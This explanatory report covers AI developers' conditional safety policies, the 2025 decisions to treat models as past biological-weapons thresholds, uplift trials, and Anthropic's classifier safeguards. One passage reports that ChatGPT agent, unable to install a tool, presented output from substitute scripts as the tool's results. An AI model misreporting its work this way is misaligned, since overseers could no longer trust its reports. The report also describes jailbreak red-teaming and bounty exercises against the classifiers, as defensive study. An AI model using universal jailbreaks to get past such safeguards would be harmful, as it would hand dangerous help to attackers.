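# The first crossings of AI developers' own capability thresholds, and the choice to release with added safeguards

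## How if-then safety policies work

An if-then safety policy, also called a conditional safety policy, is a rule that an AI developer publishes for itself. If one of its models has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified protections in place before going further. These capabilities could contribute to harm on a very large scale, and most policies cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models.

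For the first year and a half, developers judged that their models fell short of the thresholds they had set, so no model triggered the rules. A crossing is a developer's decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold, either because tests showed the capability or because the developer could not rule it out. The first crossing came in May 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and others followed, up to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

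An if-then rule has four parts: a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the rule; a test of whether a model has reached that level; the protections required once it has; and a provision for what happens if those protections are not ready. Developers call the protections safeguards, and they include trained refusals, monitoring, limits on access and computer security.

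Several terms recur in all the texts. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever steals them can run the model without its safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works reliably across a whole subject. A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks or flags a narrow class of content. Uplift is how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than with other available help, such as internet search.

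### Where the idea came from

The general scheme appeared in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic published its own policy. METR, then named ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on the idea. METR wanted a developer to write down which observations would show that continuing is unsafe, which protections contain the risk, how it will catch early warning signs, and whether it is prepared to pause if capabilities outrun protections. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer keeps its word.

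METR gave three reasons for wanting such policies. The policies could appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it too early to worry, because a developer would halt only if its tests showed danger. They would force a developer to name the protections it most needs, rather than only profess caution. They would also serve as practice for regulation, because companies would try out the tests and procedures before legislators had to require them.

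The appeal to both camps depends on accurate tests, and METR conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risk. METR reworded that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that the wording seemed to present such policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause.

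METR illustrated the logic with a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. If the developer could not keep users from getting that help, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved. Later policies mostly keep this division, in which inadequate safeguards against misuse block release and inadequate security blocks further development. For capabilities that could bring about human extinction, METR thought a developer might commit to an indefinite pause.

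In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a short description of its 2023 policy, Anthropic called its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The commitment applied whenever the company's ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. The pause was also meant as an incentive, since a company that wants to keep scaling must first solve the safety problem. Anthropic hoped that if rivals adopted the same standard, competition would produce a "race to the top".

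*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version in May 2024. If a warning sign appeared, the company would make a mitigation plan that should weigh "the overall balance of benefits and risks", which is already a looser commitment than a pause. The same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies, and METR counts four more that have joined since.

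### Three biological thresholds

Three policies were in force at the time of the first crossings: version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). Each company set a threshold for help with biological weapons, usually grouped with chemical weapons or with all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

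| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | Significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI | High, biological and chemical | Give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
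| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1 | "Significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols, so that the actor is substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event | No use of generative AI |

All three thresholds measure uplift against a world without today's chatbots. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model falls below the threshold because a rival's product is nearly as helpful. Anthropic said it wanted to see how much risk the current generation of models creates. The attackers it imagines have funding and up to a year, but start without specialised expertise. The company admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and it keeps its list of specific worrying capabilities private.

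None of the three definitions contains a number, so deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold requires judging what "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial" mean. The wordings also differ enough that the same model could plausibly cross one company's threshold but not another's.

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical capabilities carry a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" that has no ready precedent. In biology, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel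 threat without a human.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of protections. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models, and ASL-3 is the stronger set of release and security measures that a model needs once it crosses the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic also defined a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that substantially help state weapons programmes. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections but had not yet specified them.

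### The test, and who carries the burden of proof

Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. It defined that as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure combining computing power and better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. Testers use versions of the model without safety training, since a refusal could hide an ability that someone could uncover by jailbreaking or stealing the model. They also forecast how far results will improve before the next round of testing.

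The company then has to show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it cannot, it treats the model as having crossed and applies the stronger protections, which is called precautionary activation. Anthropic foresaw that this might last for "a substantial period" in which its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company could not rule out the risk.

OpenAI wrote no such presumption into its framework. It runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, and it can order deeper studies, including laboratory trials by outside evaluators. An internal committee then decides based on all the evidence. The procedure is still somewhat cautious, because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also promised to start on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross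 a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

Google DeepMind's tests have an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model may reach the Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company must assess how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draw up a response plan, though this does not count as crossing that level.

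### An invented case

Suppose a company asks people with a basic science education to write plans for growing a dangerous pathogen. Using only the internet as it was in 2023, they average 20 points out of 100. Before testing a model, the company's experts decide that an average below 30 among people using it would show that the model is safely under the threshold, and an average above 60 would show that it is over.

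With Model A, the volunteers average 23, and the forecast for the next six months adds little to that. The company releases Model A with its existing protections.

With Model B they average 45, and the experts disagree about whether the plans would work in a laboratory. The company cannot rule the capability out, so it treats B as having crossed the threshold. It adds a classifier for biological weapons content, tightens the security around the weights and confirms that B is well short of the next threshold. Outside testers spend weeks testing the classifier and find no universal jailbreak. The company releases B with the new protections.

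Model C also scores 45, but in three days a tester finds a prompt that gets past the classifier on nearly every question, and the engineers have no fix. The company can look for a stopgap, such as blocking all biology answers or passing biology questions to Model A. If a stopgap gives the same assurance, the company releases C in restricted form, much as it did B. Otherwise, it has to stop.

B and C are equally capable, but they differ in the state of their safeguards and in whether those safeguards have been found good enough. The company builds the safeguards, and in 2025 its own officers also made that finding. A developer that keeps its safeguards ahead of its models can follow an if-then policy for years without ever stopping. This was the intention, and Anthropic expected that its stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

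### What each company promised to stop

Anthropic made the broadest promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy's operative section is narrower. If the ASL-3 protections are not ready, the chief executive and a designated officer may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance. Without such measures, Anthropic must replace a released model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if their security is the problem. It must also pause the training of any model as capable as the one that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place. A footnote adds that training may then resume even if the safeguards against misuse are not ready. The policy also covers internal use, but there Anthropic accepts access controls and monitoring in place of the intensive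 adversarial testing it requires for public release.

If Anthropic had developed Model C, it would have had to withhold the model but could have kept training its successor, provided the weights were secure.

OpenAI's framework sets different restrictions for models at its High and Critical capability levels. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For biology, safeguards against misuse must be in place before external deployment, while security controls apply during development, so training and use by staff can continue. The cybersecurity rules are stricter because a High model also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development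 resume once they are specified, although another passage requires the safeguards themselves to minimise the risk during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it did.

Google DeepMind's wording was the softest. Where available mitigations may not be enough, its response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Its commitment on release was firmer. A model that has reached a Critical Capability Level becomes generally available only after a governance body has approved the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. Google DeepMind defined general availability as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users, so a limited preview could have gone ahead without that review.

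Other companies promised more on paper. METR quotes Microsoft as promising to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, and Meta as promising to stop developing a model at Meta's critical level. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. The second figure is generous because it includes Google DeepMind on the basis of its criteria for when a model's risk is acceptable, and those criteria require safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not further development".

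### Escape clauses

A company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. METR raised this problem in 2023 and proposed an escape clause that would allow a developer to lower its own protections if competitors proceeded without equivalent ones. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

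Under Anthropic's 2025 clause, which is in a footnote, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer poses a serious risk to the world by passing a threshold, or being "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would do so reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. METR's version puts the advocacy before the exception rather than alongside it.

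OpenAI set a higher bar for invoking its clause. The company must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition still allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company with a comparable model.

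Google DeepMind originally said its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, removed this sentence and the one about putting deployment or development on hold. Although the threshold itself excludes comparison with rivals, the new version made other companies' conduct one of the factors in deciding whether a model has enough protection for release. Google DeepMind reasoned that if similarly capable models are already public with few mitigations, the risk that its own release adds "is likely low". The company revised the framework again in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and Anthropic rewrote its own policy that year and dropped the promise to pause.

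## How developers judged that a biological threshold might have been reached

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Eight weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks by itself. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). Neither company claimed that its model had the capability its threshold describes. In Claude Opus 4's system card, which reports the model's tests and safety measures, Anthropic wrote that it "could not conclusively rule out" the capability. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

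Both decisions were precautionary activations. Anthropic's policy demanded one once the tests were inconclusive, whereas OpenAI's did not, and OpenAI chose the precaution.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic uses rule-out tests, in which a poor score shows that a model falls below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which aim to show that a model has the dangerous capability. Rule-in tests take far more work because they usually need a trial with human participants. Anthropic prioritized rule-out tests for Opus 4. A good score on a rule-out test leaves open whether the model has reached the threshold, so most of the evidence could not support a stronger conclusion than the one Anthropic reached.

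The finding was about biology, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no specific chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests the models for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

Anthropic's most direct measure of uplift was a planning trial. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a rubric of the key steps. The internet-only group averaged 25% (± 13 points). Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model tested alongside Opus 4, averaged 42% (± 11),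 and those with Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13). All participants made critical errors.

In each of two further tests, the model worked alone on a long task modelled on acquiring a dangerous virus. It had to design genetic sequences and write laboratory protocols. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would clear a model, a score above 80% would count as evidence that it had the capability, and anything between would require more testing. The table shows these results alongside those of two simpler tests and, where Anthropic stated it, the score of Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model.

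| Test | Line set in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet-only group | Up to 2.8 times: acceptable risk. 5 times or more: significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% clears, above 80% confirms | 83% | 55% | Lower than both |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Below 50% clears, above 80% confirms | 72% | 63.5% | Lower than both |
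| Weapons knowledge questions, out of 33, answered better than experts | 27 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, multiple-choice questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |

Opus 4 passed the score Anthropic had set for confirming the capability on one virology task and fell short of it on the other. It was no better than its predecessors at the weapons knowledge questions, a test that Anthropic considers unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, was no longer informative because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts. Opus 4 matched or exceeded the human level on three of four public tests of laboratory knowledge and fell well short on the fourth, which requires reading scientific figures. No model designed DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly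 and get past DNA suppliers' screening.

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models as an attacker might. They judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, while Sonnet 4 had improved too little to matter. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

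These test results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply enhanced protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. The test results then gave Anthropic grounds under its own policy to apply them. Anthropic was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it released the model, and it said in its announcement that it could remove or adjust the protections if it found they were unnecessary.

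Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes and to experts designing new weapons. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a gap smaller than the margin of error. A bioengineering expert spent two days with Opus 4 and found some uplift in at least one place, but rated it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the ASL-4 threshold.

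### What an uplift ratio of 2.53 can settle

The ratio is the average score of the people who had Claude divided by the average score of those who did not. For Opus 4 that is 63 ÷ 25, or about 2.5 (Anthropic's 2.53 presumably comes from unrounded averages). Anthropic had said risk would stay acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, but it concluded that Opus 4's result was too close to that limit to rule the capability out.

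The groups were small enough to justify that reading. If the 13-point margin is a standard error, the true average of the internet-only group could easily be 12% or 38%. Dividing 63 by those numbers gives 5.3, which is above both lines, and 1.7, which is below both. If the margin instead describes the spread among individual participants, the error on the average of nine people is about 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points, and the ratio ranges from 2.2 to 3.0, which still includes 2.8. An internet-only average of 22.5% instead of 25% would have made the ratio exactly 2.8.

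If people score 25% without the model, even a perfect score with it gives a ratio of only 4, so the trial could not have reached the upper line of 5. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, the trial could not have met it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. With this control group, the trial could rule out a crossing or leave the question open, but it could not confirm one.

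A larger trial would have fixed the first problem but not the harder one, which is that the trial graded documents. Anthropic calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It kept similar cutoffs anyway, to err on the side of caution. A ratio also doesn't show the level it starts from. Raising the chance of a successful attack from one in a million to 2.5 in a million gives about the same ratio as raising it from 25% to 63%, but the second increase is far more dangerous. No ratio of plan scores can settle what the threshold means by "significantly".

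### ChatGPT agent beside o3

OpenAI had come close to the same decision three months earlier. In April 2025 it released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, after its Safety Advisory Group found that o3 did not reach High in any category. But OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* warned that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known threats, and that the company expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future".

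ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family of models as o3. OpenAI ran the same four in-house biology tests on both, using versions without trained refusals, and got similar results.

| Test | Human comparison | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of making a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
| 350 questions on solving problems in virology experiments | Human average of 40% | Above | Above, but no higher than earlier models |
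| 108 questions on finding errors in laboratory protocols | PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | 43% in April, later revised downwards | Highest of the models, but below 42% |
| Questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two |

o3's score on the protocol test fell from just above the median PhD scientist's to below it after OpenAI removed more cases in which the model could have found the answers online. This problem is worse for agents that can search the web, because a high score may only mean that the agent looked up the answers. For someone planning an attack, though, a model that finds the right answer online may be nearly as useful as one that works it out.

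Eight outside testers from SecureBio's AI group tried the agent, and OpenAI published their assessment. They found the clearest difference in tasks that depend on searching. On ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on 15 virology questions that o3 usually gets wrong. It partly succeeded in a task about obtaining a pathogen by evading a safety control, and got past an error that usually stopped earlier models. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's own results. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours testing it and found that it could handle background, experimental design and protocols in a single request, while earlier models needed a separate request for each.

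OpenAI's threshold describes how much a novice gains compared with the tools of 2021, and none of this evidence measures that. OpenAI compared the model with experts, or asked experts how much they thought it would help others. OpenAI reported no trial in which novices worked with and without the agent.

OpenAI based the decision on the trend across its models. It argued that each recent improvement might look minor alone, but that together such steps could carry a model across the threshold, and that its earlier models had already been close to crossing it. This is a reasonable way to interpret a series of small gains. It also means that no particular result on the agent's tests triggered the classification, and the same reasoning could have supported classing o3 as High in April. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* records that the company took the same approach to the reasoning version of GPT-5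 in August.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind used an "alert threshold" for the kind of doubt that led Anthropic and OpenAI to activate their safeguards. A model can reach this threshold without crossing the Critical Capability Level above it. In mid-2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. In August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift. It did not find that either model had reached the corresponding Critical Capability Level.

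The labels are therefore hard to compare across companies. Deep Think's alert, ChatGPT agent's High classification and Opus 4's ASL-3 status were all given to models that their developers could not confidently place below a biological threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to that uncertainty by applying the full set of safeguards, whereas Google DeepMind's framework called for preparation. The alert is more informative in one respect, because outsiders can see from it that the company thinks the model has not yet reached the threshold. To use it, however, a company must be confident that it can distinguish a model near the threshold from one past it, and Anthropic and OpenAI could not do so with their tests.

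Neither Meta nor xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a biological crossing that summer, and outsiders had less evidence about their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic's trial and none like it at the other six, which were Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two Chinese companies. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a standing instruction to the model to refuse requests that show clear intent to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer could give that instruction to a model of any ability, so it doesn't show whether xAI thought a threshold was near.

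### The laboratory trial

The largest gap in the 2025 evidence was whether better plans lead to better laboratory work. Anthropic had tried to measure this in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic protocols. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but that everyone did surprisingly well. The company took the strong overall performance as a hint that unwritten laboratory skill might be a smaller barrier than many experts thought. It said it was co-sponsoring a larger study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

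Those two organisations funded the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use AI models as well. The AI group had access to Opus 4, o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and others, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology.

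The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use as a delivery vehicle. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them no training beyond laboratory safety and a four-hour introduction to AI models. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

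The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is no detectable difference. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, which just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, all except the final completion of one task.

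The null result on the main measure is weak evidence because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact. Its best estimate was that AI models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

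That range is the closest available check on Anthropic's ratio. Its top is just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable, but the range is based on how often people completed laboratory tasks, and Anthropic's ratio on scores for written plans. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task, and novices may lack the knowledge to spot such mistakes, so a model that beats experts in a quiz may help a beginner less than its score suggests. Participants with and without AI models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those who used models grew less convinced of their value, while those who had none grew more convinced that one would have helped.

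The trial also leaves out factors that could make real uplift higher or lower than it measured. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately instead of as one project. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A determined person who learned to use the models well might have gained more than the participants did, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

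### The "zone of ambiguity", and CB-1 and CB-2

By the time the trial appeared, Anthropic had stopped expecting this kind of evidence to settle the matter. In February 2026 it announced a new version of its policy and conceded that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Biology was its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Better studies took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they ended.

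Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most public multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk have saturated. Models now score well above experts on them, whereas in early 2023 they mostly scored below. These benchmarks can no longer distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. When it could not say whether its model had crossed one, it had little evidence to offer them. This was one of the reasons it gave for rewriting the policy.

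Anthropic's thresholds in 2026 separate known chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, from novel ones, CB-2. It judged that its most capable models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The evidence included a new trial of virology planning for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial extract from the model's system card, gives averages of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for participants with Mythos Preview as an agent. The ratio is about 2.5, almost the same as the one that left Opus 4's status in doubt a year earlier, though the two trials set different tasks. The difference in critical failures was more informative. They averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

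The line between the two thresholds has also become harder to draw. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That judgement depends on whether the model's help extends to weapons nobody has made before, which is harder to test safely than help with known ones.

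### Were the findings too cautious, or too late?

The laboratory trial is the best support for the view that the 2025 findings were too cautious. Mid-2025 models, with their biology classifiers off, did not help noticeably more novices complete the core tasks. Some of the companies' own tests also supported this view. Opus 4's uplift ratio was within the limit Anthropic had set, and every participant's plan had a critical failure. Seven biosecurity experts who each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent told OpenAI that it would mainly help graduate students and researchers who already had lab experience. They thought its errors could set even semi-experienced people back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, who would be even less able to notice such errors.

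A critic could add that repeated precautionary findings make the threshold less meaningful. If a company declares a crossing whenever its tests are inconclusive, and the tests always become inconclusive as models improve, then the public learns from a crossing only that the tests no longer give a clear answer.

Anthropic had answered the first of these complaints before the trial's results came out. It said that biological attacks with AI help were unlikely but could have enormous consequences, so waiting for proof could be a worse mistake than acting without it. It also pointed out that the evidence had changed quickly. A 2023 experiment with a design similar to its planning trial had found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with AI models and plans written with only the internet, but by 2025 the difference was large.

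The opposite complaint, that the findings came too late, relies on the models released just before the crossings. OpenAI's in-house tests found little difference between o3 and ChatGPT agent, yet OpenAI released o3 in April classed as below High. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks such results, o3 scored 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test. That is twice the expert average. OpenAI deployed significant safeguards with o3, but its framework did not require them to meet the High standard. ChatGPT agent did add an ability to search and combine sources, which SecureBio's testers thought would be useful to an attacker. But o3 could already browse, and OpenAI had never published a result that placed o3 safely below the High threshold.

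Anthropic could face a milder version of the charge over Sonnet 4, which it released under the older ASL-2 protections. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, both in the middle range that Anthropic had reserved for additional evaluation. Anthropic weighed these scores against a much lower uplift ratio, the Deloitte testers' view that the model was clearly weaker than Opus 4, and its own expectation that further testing would not change the result. It also conceded that participants in the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic has warned, about a different test, of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. Comparing each new model mainly with the last one risks the same mistake.

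Lateness is the more damaging of the two complaints, because a policy that puts the burden of proof on the developer should err on the early side. It applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. OpenAI had said publicly that it expected a crossing three months before it declared one, and most of the case it made in July was already available in April. The laboratory trial suggests that the delay probably did little harm, but it does not excuse the delay, since nobody had the results at the time. Showing with confidence that the safeguards were unnecessary would take a larger trial with more practised users, and newer models would again be out before it finished. Anthropic had said that it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further study showed that the model fell below the threshold. Nine months later, it was still saying that it had been improving them since activating them.

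## The safeguards against biological misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI could not confidently place Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent below a biological capability threshold, so they based their case for release on safeguards.

Both companies were mainly concerned about attackers with little training in biology, who would need a model's help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. A single useful answer would not help such a person much, but a universal jailbreak would let them get answers at every step. The companies therefore concentrated on making universal jailbreaks hard to find and on quickly closing any that people found.

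### How Anthropic's ASL-3 protections handle a request

Anthropic starts from a written list, which it calls a constitution, that sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that could be legitimate but are also relevant to the weapons scenarios the company worries about. The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's chemical weapons example, explaining high-school chemistry is harmless, while acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production is harmful. Without the permitted entries, a classifier refuses too many innocent questions.

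Next, a language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each entry. Software creates variations by translating and paraphrasing these examples and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a model also generates new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless material and trains its classifiers, which are also language models, on the whole set. When a new threat emerges, the company can revise the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

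When a user sends a request, one classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. If the prompt passes, a second classifier scores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. The score estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if the score exceeds a set limit. Judging this early is hard because the training labels apply to whole answers, and a dangerous answer may open with harmless sentences. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually switched from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far, because in real use a stopped answer cannot resume. Claude itself is also trained to refuse harmful requests, as ASL-2 already required.

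After a conversation, offline classifiers scan stored traffic within the limits of Anthropic's retention and privacy rules. They can be larger and slower than the first classifiers because no user is waiting for them. They run too late to block an answer, but they can find jailbreaks that the first classifiers missed and measure how often those classifiers raise false alarms. Anthropic also pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

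Once Anthropic learns of a flaw, it uses a language model to write many variations of the attack and retrains the classifier on them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing, which it split in half by date. Training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected to fix many flaws within one to ten days, and to need weeks or months for any that required a new kind of defence.

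Some legitimate users need content that the classifiers block. Anthropic manually checks whether each organisation is genuine, how good its security is and whether it has kept to the usage policy, then exempts approved organisations from certain classifiers. It keeps monitoring them and can turn the classifiers back on.

These protections are not meant to block commonly available single facts, such as a chemical formula, though they often do. Nor are they mainly aimed at jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or that degrade the model's answers so much that an attacker gains little. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to other weapons in the CBRN-3 threshold. The company acknowledged that its protections were weaker against attackers who need only a little help, or who take a route to a weapon that it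 had not focused on.

### Catch rates, false alarms and cost

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but in more than 3,000 estimated hours nobody found a method that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype was too strict to use, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

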